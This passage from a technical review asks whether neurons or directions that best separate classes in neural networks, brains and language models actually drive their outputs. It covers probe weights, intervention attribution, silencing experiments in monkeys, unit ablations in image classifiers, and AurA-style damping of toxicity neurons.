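In this example, x₁ has variance 3.27, x₂ has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. With w = (1, 2), the first entry of the pattern is 3.27 − 2 × 0.30 = 2.67, and the second is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0. The pattern correctly shows that only x₁ differs between the classes.

Each channel's covariance with the label also gives the pattern, so scoring components one at a time largely avoids the filter problem. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels and compared several measures with the true pattern. Covariance with the label reproduced it almost perfectly, while the raw weights of a classifier trained with no penalty on their size scored only 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation with the label scored only 0.87, because it fell wherever a strong distractor overlapped with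 the signal. AUC should fall there too, since noise also lowers it, so it is not an ideal substitute for covariance.

In brain research, the researcher's classifier does the subtraction, but in a neural network, later layers may do it. If the output is x₁ − x₂, x₂ has a large effect on the output even though its AUC may be 0.5. If only the probe does the subtraction, x₂ may have no effect on the output. Neither the filter nor the pattern shows whether the network itself does the subtraction.

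Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, identified another way in which a probe can give weight to the wrong directions. They studied linear regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. If the directions in activation space are uncorrelated with each other, the probe's weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance along the direction + penalty)

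Suppose one direction has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2, while another has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Ordinary regression, which has no penalty, gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the probe puts most of its weight on the direction in which the activations barely vary. Ridge regression adds a penalty, and a penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.48 and 0.01.

Emneby and colleagues tested an ordinary probe and a ridge probe on a small transformer trained to predict sequences from a process with three hidden states. The ordinary probe recovered the probabilities of the hidden states with about one-fortieth of the ridge probe's error, but steering with it had almost no effect on the output. Over 90 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight was on a single direction with almost no variance. The ordinary probe also predicted better than the ridge probe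 on held-out sequences, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

They also looked for a direction that represents a person's year of birth in Llama-2-7B. To test a direction, they replaced one person's value along it with another's and checked whether the model's answer moved towards the second person's decade of birth. Editing along the ordinary probe's direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no edit, while editing along the ridge probe's direction reduced it to 7.1. A direction trained directly on the results of such edits reduced the error to 6.4, and the ridge probe's direction was only 26° away from it.

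A direction found by decoding can therefore work almost as well as one found by intervention. But Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty size that gave the best edits on the same data they used to report their results. Choosing it by predictive accuracy on new data would have been less reliable. In Llama-2-7B, the ordinary probe did predict worse on held-out prompts, where its error rose to 0.38 compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe, but in the small transformer the ordinary probe predicted better.

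### Measuring the effect of a specified edit

The toy examples show that how well a component separates the cases can differ from how much it affects the output. Guo and colleagues give a general account of when this happens. Let H be the activations for a prompt and F(H) the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the activations. Steering uses the same edit for every prompt, while ablation removes whatever the component contributed, so its edit varies from prompt to prompt.

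The actual effect of the intervention is the average of F(H + Δ(H)) − F(H) over the prompts. To estimate it, Guo and colleagues use the gradient ∇F(H), which contains the rate at which the output changes as each number in H increases. Multiplying each number's edit by its rate and adding up the results gives the approximate change for one prompt. The average over prompts is the intervention attribution:

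α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

For example, if F = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the edit adds 0.5 to x₁, the attribution is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The calculation requires access to the network's weights and one backward pass per prompt, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

### Why observations leave the effect open

A researcher who has only recorded activations and outputs cannot compute the gradient in this way. To see what is missing, suppose the recordings cover two prompts. On the first, the activations are (0, 0) and the output is 0. On the second, the activations are (1, 1) and the output is 1. Any function of the following form fits these observations, whatever the value of t:

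F(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂)

x₁ equals x₂ on both prompts, so the term with t is zero. An edit that adds 1 to x₁ alone changes the output by t, which could be 0, 5 or −5, but the AUC of x₁ is 1 whatever the value of t.

Guo and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. They define V as the space spanned by the differences between all observed activation vectors. In the example, V is the diagonal line on which x₁ and x₂ rise together. They then add to F a linear function that is zero on all the observed activations but has a slope ζ perpendicular to V. No observed output changes, so AUC, correlations, probe weights and every other statistic of the observed activations and outputs stay the same. But the attribution changes by the dot product of ζ and the average edit. If the average edit has any part outside V, they can choose ζ to give the attribution any value, including one with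 the opposite sign.

The actual effect of a full-sized edit changes by the same amount, so this part of the theory applies to more than small edits. With few prompts, it is easy to produce an edit outside V, because n prompts span at most n − 1 dimensions, while the residual stream of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 at each token position.

The effect of an edit inside V can also be ambiguous. Suppose x is −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the output always equals x. F = x and F = x³ both fit these data, but their gradients at the observed points are 1 and 3, respectively.

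If the activations vary freely in every direction and there is enough data, the recordings may be enough to determine which components affect the output, but AUC can still fail to identify them. Suppose x₁ is a noisy copy of x₂ and the output is x₂. A regression on both would correctly give x₁ a weight of zero, because the noise makes x₁ distinguishable from x₂. The AUC of x₁ would still be high.

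### Why a probe's prediction and the attribution differ

AUC ranks components without predicting how much an edit will change the output. To get such a prediction from observations, a researcher can fit a linear probe that predicts the output from the component's activation, then multiply the slope by the average edit. Guo and colleagues call the result the probe-implied change, ρ. They show that it differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

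ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

Three small examples from their paper each isolate one term. The last column of the table gives the actual average effect of the full edit.

| Activations | Output F | Edit | Probe, ρ | Attribution, α | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| H = (X, X) | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
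| x is 0 or 2, equally often | x² ÷ 4 | set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts in place of the network's average local sensitivity. In the first row, the output x³ rises from −1 to 1 as x does, so the fitted slope is 1. The local sensitivity is the gradient of x³, which is 3 at both points, so the residual is 1 − 3 = −2. The residual is zero if the output is a straight-line function of the activations, or if the activations follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction.

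The second row is the duplicate again. In the observed prompts, the output rises by 1 whenever x₁ does, so a probe on x₁ predicts a change of 1. The gradient of F = x₂ is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so the attribution is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The omitted-variable term accounts for the whole gap between these two values. A rise in x₁ always comes with a rise in x₂ in these prompts, so the probe's pattern is (1, 1) and its prediction includes the effect of x₂, whereas the edit changes only x₁.

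The choice of token position can cause the same kind of error. If a probe reads a latent only at the last token and the latent never fires there, the probe implies that ablating the latent will do nothing, even if the latent matters a lot at earlier tokens.

The edit-gradient covariance arises when the size of the edit and the sensitivity of the output vary together. In the third row, ablation changes x by 0 on half of the prompts and by −2 on the others. The gradient, x ÷ 2, is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second. Multiplying the average edit by the average gradient gives −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, but multiplying them on each prompt and then averaging gives −1. The covariance is the difference, −0.5. It can be large for latents that rarely fire, and it is always zero for steering because every prompt gets the same edit.

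This row also shows that the attribution differs from the true effect. The ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and does nothing on the rest, so its average effect is −0.5. The probe happens to be exactly right because the ablated state, x = 0, is among the observed cases. The attribution is twice as large as it should be because it is calculated as if the output kept falling at its initial rate as x falls from 2 to 0. In the first row, the attribution is closer than the probe but still too small.

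### How far the theory reaches

The claim that the attribution could take any value depends on which functions count as possible. Guo and colleagues allow any linear function to be added to F. Some of the resulting functions could not be a language model's log-probabilities, because a log-probability never exceeds zero and a linear function can grow without limit. A known limit on the size of the gradient, for example, would restrict the attribution to a finite range. A limit on how quickly the gradient changes would not, because adding a linear function shifts the gradient by the same amount everywhere.

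The ambiguity would also remain if F were restricted to real network architectures. If every observed activation is zero along some direction, a network could have any weights on that direction and still produce the same observed outputs. Edits along that direction would have different effects depending on those weights.

The decomposition exactly accounts for the gap between the probe and the attribution, but the attribution only approximates the effects of ordinary-sized and large edits. A researcher who plans to remove a component completely, or to steer with a large multiple of a direction, still has to run the intervention. Guo and colleagues ran single-latent ablations in four language models and found that their attributions predicted the results better than the probes did.

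The theory is also compatible with separability being informative in practice. Components with a high AUC may have larger effects on average than random ones. There is some reason to expect this, because training adjusts later weights to use signals that improve the output. Guo and colleagues consider such scores useful for finding candidates. In the image-generator study by Jiang and colleagues, suppressing the selected latents worked and suppressing random ones did not, which is consistent with this view.

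## What did earlier work on brains, image classifiers and language probes find?

Long before anyone ranked the components of a language model, neuroscientists asked whether cells that predict behaviour also contribute to it. Researchers studying image classifiers and language models later faced the same question. In all three fields, researchers began to test predictive components by silencing or changing them.

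### Choice probability and the silencing of brain areas

In 1996, Britten, Newsome and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the activity of single neurons predicts a monkey's choices (*A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*). They recorded from 299 neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex whose neurons respond to motion in particular directions. Four monkeys watched a patch of moving dots, only some of which moved in the same direction, and reported that direction by looking at one of two targets.

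A neuron's firing and the monkey's choice will agree on many trials simply because both depend on the dots' motion, so Britten and colleagues compared only trials with the same strength and direction of motion. When the motion was weak, both the choice and the firing varied across these trials. They defined choice probability as the probability that the neuron fires more on a random trial where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on a random trial where it chose the opposite direction. This is an AUC with the monkey's choice as the label and the stimulus held fixed.

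The average was about 0.55, and neurons fired about 7 per cent more when the monkey chose their preferred direction. The link weakened or disappeared when the task changed so that the neuron's signal was less informative. Britten and colleagues considered this consistent with monkeys basing their choices on the pooled signals of many MT neurons.

Holding the stimulus fixed removes one shared cause of the firing and the choice, but others remain. For example, a decision forming elsewhere in the brain could feed back to the neuron. In *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017) separated the influences of the stimulus and the choice in two other brain areas. In one of them, the ventral intraparietal area, choice-related signals dominated the neurons' responses and could not be predicted from how the neurons responded to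 the stimulus.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*. They compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity builds up over a trial much as it would if the brain were accumulating evidence for a decision. They recorded from both areas in two monkeys, then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and used electrodes to confirm that the neurons had stopped firing.

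| Area | Average choice probability | Sessions with the drug | Fall in sensitivity to motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |

LIP predicted choices better than MT, but silencing it had a smaller effect. When Katz and colleagues moved the dots to a part of the visual field that the silenced MT neurons did not cover, performance recovered, so the drug had not just made the monkeys drowsy. Silencing LIP did change behaviour on another task, in which the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area about 9 per cent less often, and their eye movements to that side became less accurate. LIP was therefore causally relevant to the free-choice task, although silencing it had no measurable effect on the dot task.

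Two areas are too few to show how choice probability and causal effect are related in general. The two measurements also differ in scale, because choice probability describes single neurons while the drug silenced a region about 5 mm across. But the experiment shows that a much higher AUC need not come with a larger causal effect.

### The dispute over compensation

The LIP result could also be explained by other parts of the brain taking over when LIP was silenced. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this, such as a deficit that faded within a session or from one session to the next, and found none. They also put both targets on the side served by the silenced LIP, to reduce any help from the other half of the brain, and performance still did not clearly change.

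Later experiments made compensation more plausible. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small clusters of neurons in MT, the area whose importance was undisputed. Strong suppression biased the monkeys against the neurons' preferred direction, but the effect faded over tens of minutes. It was also largely absent when the dots and the suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds, so an experimenter who used only long trials could have concluded that these neurons did not matter.

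In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced LIP in four monkeys, inactivating about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys made fewer choices towards the side opposite the silenced area. In most sessions this bias had almost disappeared by 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session to session. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections used by Katz and colleagues left many relevant neurons active, which would make the effect weaker and compensation faster. They conclude that a brain area can play a causal role in a decision without being necessary for it.

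The two studies partly agree, because Jeurissen and colleagues found a bias towards one side but no consistent effect on sensitivity to the evidence. The dispute is therefore partly about which output to measure. The effect of silencing the neurons also depends on where the stimulus appears. Katz and colleagues placed a target, but not the dots, in the area the silenced neurons covered. In work the University of Chicago reported in 2019, Yang Zhou and David Freedman compared the two arrangements and found a larger impairment when the dots were in that area. Freedman concluded that the brain region may matter even more for interpreting what an animal sees than for planning its next action.

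In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (June 2026), Hou, Laamerad and colleagues measured choice probability before and after silencing neurons. They recorded local field potentials in the visual areas MT and V4. These signals are the summed electrical activity around an electrode, and they persist when the nearby neurons stop firing. Before silencing, two frequency bands predicted the monkeys' choices about equally well, with choice probabilities of 0.521 for high-gamma activity (70–150 Hz) and 0.526 for low-gamma (30–70 Hz). After silencing, the high-gamma value fell to chance, at 0.501, while the low-gamma value barely changed, at 0.521.

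The low-gamma signal still predicted the monkeys' choices after local neurons had stopped firing, when it could not have influenced those choices through them. The high-gamma signal disappeared, as expected if it had a causal role, but this evidence is incomplete because high-gamma activity closely follows local firing and would fade when firing stopped whether or not that firing influenced the choices. Silencing these areas made the monkeys worse at the tasks, which is stronger evidence that the areas matter.

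### Selective units in image classifiers

Image classifiers allow cleaner experiments, since a researcher can remove any unit exactly and rerun the network on the same images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a measure from neuroscience, the class selectivity index. For each unit, they found the class of images with the highest average activation and compared it with the average over all other classes:

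selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. The index is 0 when the averages are equal and 1 when the unit responds to only one class. Selectivity is related to AUC, but the two can differ sharply. A unit that fires on 5 per cent of dog images and on nothing else has a selectivity of 1 but an AUC of 0.525. A unit whose value is always 1.1 on dogs and 1.0 on other images has an AUC of 1 but a selectivity of about 0.05. Results about selectivity therefore apply to AUC only by analogy.

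Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's error grew. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to how much the error grew, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, selective units were also no more important than the others.

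Part of the negative correlation may come from pooling units across layers. Selectivity rose with depth, while ablations did more damage in early layers, and those trends alone would make selective units look unimportant. But when Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they still found a negative relationship in the early layers and no relationship in the later ones. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance and that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

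Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed that selective units matter little for overall accuracy, then measured accuracy for each class separately. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and one of its units responded to beds. Ablating that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Such losses barely change the average, because a 23-point drop on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

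In the last convolutional layer, ablating a single unit reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units. The drop for the worst-affected class tended to be larger when the unit was more selective, a relationship that Morcos and colleagues had not found for overall accuracy.

The worst-case drop tends to overstate a unit's effect, since the largest of 365 changes will usually be above zero by luck. But luck is a poor explanation for the bed unit's result, because a 23-point drop on 200 test images per class is a net loss of 46 correct answers, and both of the damaged classes are places with beds. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that the class damaged most is not always the one the unit is selective for. This is a harder problem for anyone selecting components, because a researcher who relied on selectivity could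 expect damage to the wrong class.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups. For each class, they repeatedly ablated the unit whose removal most reduced performance on that class. Removing five units lowered performance by an average of 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. This shows that a few units carry much of what the network uses for a class. Because the procedure chose units by how much their removal reduced performance, the result does not show that selectivity would find them.

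### Redundancy, and whether networks need selective units

Unlike the monkeys, a network with fixed weights cannot relearn a task over a few hundred trials, but redundant units can still hide the effect of a single ablation. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos considered this a serious weakness of single-unit ablation. They report that Amjad and colleagues (2018) found no benefit from selectivity when they ablated units one at a time, but found a mild benefit when they ablated many together.

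Leavitt and Morcos chose a different experiment and changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of the units, with a coefficient α to set its strength:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α lowers selectivity. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, an α of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Accuracy was still at its original level when selectivity reached 0.12, and declined only once selectivity fell below about 0.10. In a second network, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by only 2 per cent. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α, and at the largest, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25 per cent.

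A network might reduce the penalty by spreading a class signal over many units, so that no single unit looks selective but a weighted sum of them does. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sum in each layer. The selectivity of these sums also fell as the penalty grew, although it stayed above that of the individual units. In the last two convolutional layers it hardly changed, which suggests that some class signals remained close to the network's output.

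This experiment shows that these networks don't need selective units to classify well. It doesn't show whether an ordinary network uses the selective units it has, because a network trained under a penalty has learned a different solution. The ablations by Zhou and colleagues are more relevant to a researcher who wants to edit a network that has already been trained.

The importance of class-selective units may also depend on the stage of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data. A unit could therefore help the network learn a class but contribute little once training is finished.

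### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) described the best-known selective unit in a language model. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with about 92 per cent accuracy, almost as well as a classifier that used every unit. When they held the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote, the text became positive or negative to match.

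The unit thus separated the cases and could also steer the output. The effects of ablating it on performance were less clear, and Leavitt and Morcos call them "equivocal". In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the neuron from the inputs to a sentiment classifier that used the network's activations, and the classifier did almost as well. A classifier using 100 random neurons could outperform one using only the sentiment neuron.

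These results show that sentiment can be decoded from many other units. They do not show whether the network needs the neuron to generate text, because the ablation removed the neuron from the classifier's input without changing the network's computation. The ablation result is therefore compatible with the steering result.

### What a probe can learn by itself

By then, probing had become a standard way to study language models. Barez and colleagues place its most productive period between 2016 and 2019, when researchers found that probes could read parts of speech, sentence length and much else from a network's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of this success was due to the probe itself.

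Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Run" might always get label 7 and "table" label 31. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They subtracted a probe's accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real one. Linear and more complex probes identified parts of speech about equally well, but the complex probes were much better at memorising random labels, so their success with parts of speech was weaker evidence about the network.

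A control task is stricter than shuffling the labels of individual examples, because shuffled labels leave the probe nothing consistent to memorise. Control tasks became a common check on claims that a property is decodable, but a probe can easily pass one by decoding a property that the network never uses.

### Removing what a probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether BERT, an early transformer language model, uses a given property. To remove the property from BERT's activations, they trained a linear probe to predict it and subtracted the part of every activation vector that lay along the probe's directions. They repeated this with new probes trained on what was left, until a new linear probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

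In one version of the test, BERT could see each word it had to output, and it was right about 94 per cent of the time. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun or verb, lowered this to about 62 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 90. BERT was evidently using something in the part-of-speech directions. A probe was about 85 per cent accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59 per cent from always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information had almost no effect on BERT's accuracy. Across properties, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much removal lowered BERT's accuracy.

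The most dramatic drop in accuracy came almost entirely from the size of the edit. Removing information about the grammatical relations between words cut accuracy to about 7 per cent, but it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in each vector. Removing 738 random dimensions cut accuracy to about 12 per cent. Without this random control, the result would have looked like strong evidence that BERT depends on grammatical relations.

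The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, so even if removal has no effect, the network could still be using a nonlinear trace of the property. The directions it removes may also carry other information, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the property.

### When the best neurons for a probe are the wrong ones to edit

Amnesic probing removes whole directions. The evidence on individual neurons was mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study by Dalvi and colleagues, who used the weights of a probe to find neurons selective for linguistic features. They found that ablating these neurons did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

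Antverg and Belinkov (2022) examined this kind of neuron ranking in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. Researchers usually judged a ranking by giving the top neurons to the same probe that had produced it. High accuracy could then come from a good ranking or only from a good probe, and it didn't show that the model used the neurons in either case. Antverg and Belinkov combined each ranking with different probes to separate the two explanations, and edited the top neurons inside two multilingual language models to test whether the models used them.

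To change a word from singular to plural, for example, they shifted the chosen neurons from their typical values on singular words to their typical values on plural ones. They counted the edit as a success if the model output the same word in its other form. The neurons most useful to a probe were often not the ones that changed the output most when edited. Ranking neurons by the difference between their class means worked better for editing than either of the two probe-based rankings.

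That simple ranking is a form of discriminative selection, so the result counts against choosing neurons by their usefulness to a probe but gives some support to scoring them individually by how well they separate the classes.

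## Does damping the neurons that best detect toxicity reduce toxic output?

Some of the best evidence that discriminative selection can work comes from Suau and colleagues, who damped neurons to make language models less toxic. Three of them had earlier ranked neurons for the opposite purpose of adding a concept to a model's text.

### Expert neurons

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, called a neuron an expert on a concept if its activation predicts whether a sentence contains that concept. They took each neuron's maximum activation over each sentence and ranked the neurons by how well this value predicted the concept, measured by average precision. To add the concept to a model's text, they fixed each of the top k neurons at its average maximum activation over sentences that contained the concept.

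In one example, GPT2-L continued the words "Once upon a time" with some of its expert neurons for birds held at fixed values. With 60 of its 414,720 neurons fixed, the continuation mentioned house sparrows. With 200, it broke down into repetitions of the word "bird". In a smaller model, making "he" and "she" equally likely after phrases about occupations, such as "The nurse said that", required fixing a median of about 15 neurons for the concept "woman" and 4 for "man".

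They also compared the top 30 neurons with lower-ranked groups of 30 and with random groups, using two prompts. The top group raised the probability of the intended pronoun the most, and lower-ranked groups generally had smaller effects. But the effect rose again for neurons 121–150 on one prompt and 91–120 on the other, so rank only roughly predicted the effect. The edits may also have differed in size, because setting a neuron to its typical value for the concept changes its activation more when the neuron separates the classes widely.

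Suau and colleagues reported in that paper that setting the experts to zero did not remove a concept, although they gave no measurements. Redundancy could explain why removing a concept was harder than adding one. Forcing a few neurons to high values may be enough to add birds to a story, but zeroing the same few may leave other bird neurons active.

### How AurA damps neurons

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau and colleagues returned to the problem of removal with a damping method called AurA ("AUROC adaptation"). Their labelled sentences came from Jigsaw, a dataset of Wikipedia comments. They scored the outputs of both matrix multiplications in each MLP, so some of their "neurons" are numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

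AurA multiplies the activation of every neuron with an AUC above 0.5 by 2 × (1 − AUC), which is 0.3 for an AUC of 0.85. Few neurons are damped more than this. The lowest factors in the models tested were between about 0.2 and 0.3, which correspond to AUCs of 0.9 and 0.85. Each neuron's factor is the same for every input, so a developer can multiply it into the model's weights once, and the edited model runs as fast as before.

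Many neurons pass the threshold of 0.5 by luck, since about half of all uninformative neurons should score above it. But with 2,500 sentences, the AUC of an uninformative neuron has a standard deviation of only about 0.014, so almost all of these neurons should score below 0.53 and keep at least 94 per cent of their activation.

Damping neurons in proportion to their AUC, as AurA does, damages a model's predictions much less than setting them to zero or scaling them all equally. Suau and colleagues measured this damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. In MPT-7B, setting every neuron with an AUC above 0.5 to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 6 to more than 1,000. Multiplying all of these neurons by the same factor also raised it above 1,000, even with the best factor they found. AurA raised it by only 0.34.

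### What happened to toxicity

To measure toxicity, Suau and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead models to write toxic text. They generated 25 continuations for each of 5,000 openings and used a classifier to label each continuation as toxic or not. The toxicity score is the share of openings with at least one continuation labeled toxic.

AurA was compared with zeroing only the top-ranked neurons. The number of neurons to zero was chosen separately for each model, to minimize toxicity while keeping the rise in perplexity below 2.

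| Model | Toxicity, no edit | Toxicity, zeroing | Toxicity, AurA | Perplexity, no edit | Perplexity, AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.98 |
| Llama 2 | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.96 |
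| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.96 |

AurA cut the toxicity score by more than half in Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, but by about a quarter in GPT2-XL. The neurons that best detected toxicity had lower AUCs in GPT2-XL than in the other models, which may explain the weaker result. AurA also damps neurons with lower AUCs less, so the edit was milder.

Zeroing had little effect in five of the models but reduced toxicity more than AurA in Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. In Mistral-7B it also raised perplexity less than AurA did, to 6.78. But in Llama 2 it lowered the average score on five question-answering tests by 4 points, while AurA barely changed it. Zeroing experts can therefore remove a concept in some models, contrary to the earlier finding. Llama 2 and Mistral-7B have a different type of MLP from the other models, and Suau and colleagues suggest that this may matter.

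Human judges saw a smaller improvement than the benchmark measured. They compared continuations from the original model with continuations from the edited model, in pairs, and rated the edited model's as less toxic in 35 per cent of cases, more toxic in 14 per cent and equally toxic in the rest. The benchmark counts an opening as toxic if any of 25 continuations is toxic, so its score can change a lot even if most continuations were already harmless. The judges also found the edited model's text less coherent in 32 per cent of cases and more coherent in 14 per cent. For Llama 2, it was less coherent in half of cases.

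The edit's effect also depends on what the labelled examples cover. In a version of Falcon-7B trained to follow instructions, AurA halved toxicity on average when the instructions asked for toxic text. But when the instruction was to write like "a combative, unethical, and foolish person", the toxicity score fell only from 0.767 to 0.697. Suau and colleagues suggest that the Jigsaw comments may not capture concepts such as foolishness.

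### An effect of the group

All these reductions could in principle come from general damage to the models. The best evidence against this is a control experiment by Suau and colleagues in MPT-7B. Halving the activations of the top-ranked neurons cut toxicity by a factor of up to 2.3, while halving those of random neurons, in a test repeated five times, raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged. The selected neurons therefore affect toxicity as a group, at least in this model.

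This control tests uniform halving, whereas AurA damps each neuron by a different amount. A closer control would keep AurA's damping factors but shuffle them among the neurons.

If damping a group of neurons reduces toxicity, that does not show that every neuron in the group matters. Toxicity may fall just as much when only 50 of 2,000 damped neurons make toxic words more likely as when all 2,000 do.

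The AurA results also don't show that neurons with higher AUCs have larger effects on toxicity. AurA removes 70 per cent of the activation of a neuron with an AUC of 0.85, but only 10 per cent of the activation of one with an AUC of 0.55. If the first neuron contributed more to the fall in toxicity, that could be because it received a larger edit. To compare the two, a researcher would have to edit them separately and by comparable amounts.

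### Later comparisons

AurA also reduced toxicity in newer models, but other methods have since outperformed it. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), who include some of AurA's inventors, compared it with several alternatives in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier labelled toxic.

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
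|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.17 | 5.80 |
| AurA | 2.12 | 1.90 |
| Inference-time intervention | 0.74 | 1.60 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54 | 1.38 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 1.35 |

Inference-time intervention adds a direction found by a probe to the outputs of attention heads. Mean-AcT shifts each activation by the difference between its averages on non-toxic and toxic text. Linear-AcT also rescales each activation so that its spread on toxic text matches its spread on non-toxic text. Both AcT methods edit every activation in the chosen layers instead of selecting neurons by AUC, and use the labelled examples to decide how far to move each one.

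Reducing toxicity therefore doesn't require selecting neurons by AUC, and on these models doing so wasn't the most effective approach. However, AurA did less harm to general knowledge than Linear-AcT. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Gemma2-2B scored 53.1 per cent without an edit, 53.0 with AurA and 51.3 with Linear-AcT.

AurA reduced toxicity but did not improve truthfulness. On a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions, AurA changed Llama3-8B's accuracy from 25.5 to 25.3 per cent, while Linear-AcT raised it to 33.2. AurA can only damp neurons, which may make it better at removing a behaviour than adding one. When Rodríguez and colleagues applied AurA to image generators, the images were noisy.

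More recent methods have moved further from selecting individual neurons. *LinEAS* (2025) learns edits to many layers together, and reports that Linear-AcT and inference-time intervention can slightly increase toxicity if applied to the wrong type of layer. In *Steering by Influence* (2026), most of the best results on toxicity came from weighting the training examples by their estimated influence. Ranking the examples by influence captured information that ranking them by their activations did not.

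In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) applied AurA's formula to models that take both images and text. They computed the AUCs from pairs of toxic and harmless replies about images. The share of harmful replies fell from 45.0 to 4.5 per cent on average. They compared the method with other defences but not with damping random neurons. The edit was also broad, because an unusually large share of neurons in these models scored above 0.5. This leaves some doubt about whether the drop depended on which neurons were damped.

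A second experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that damping can damage a model in ways a toxicity score doesn't measure. They damped LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the image-and-text models, using factors computed from text alone. The harmful rate was 6 per cent, the same as with factors computed from images and text. But 161 of the 313 replies were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 when the factors came from images and text. The model also kept 78.7 per cent of its score on a test of general ability, compared with 92.9 per cent with the image-and-text factors.

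### Detection experts and generation experts

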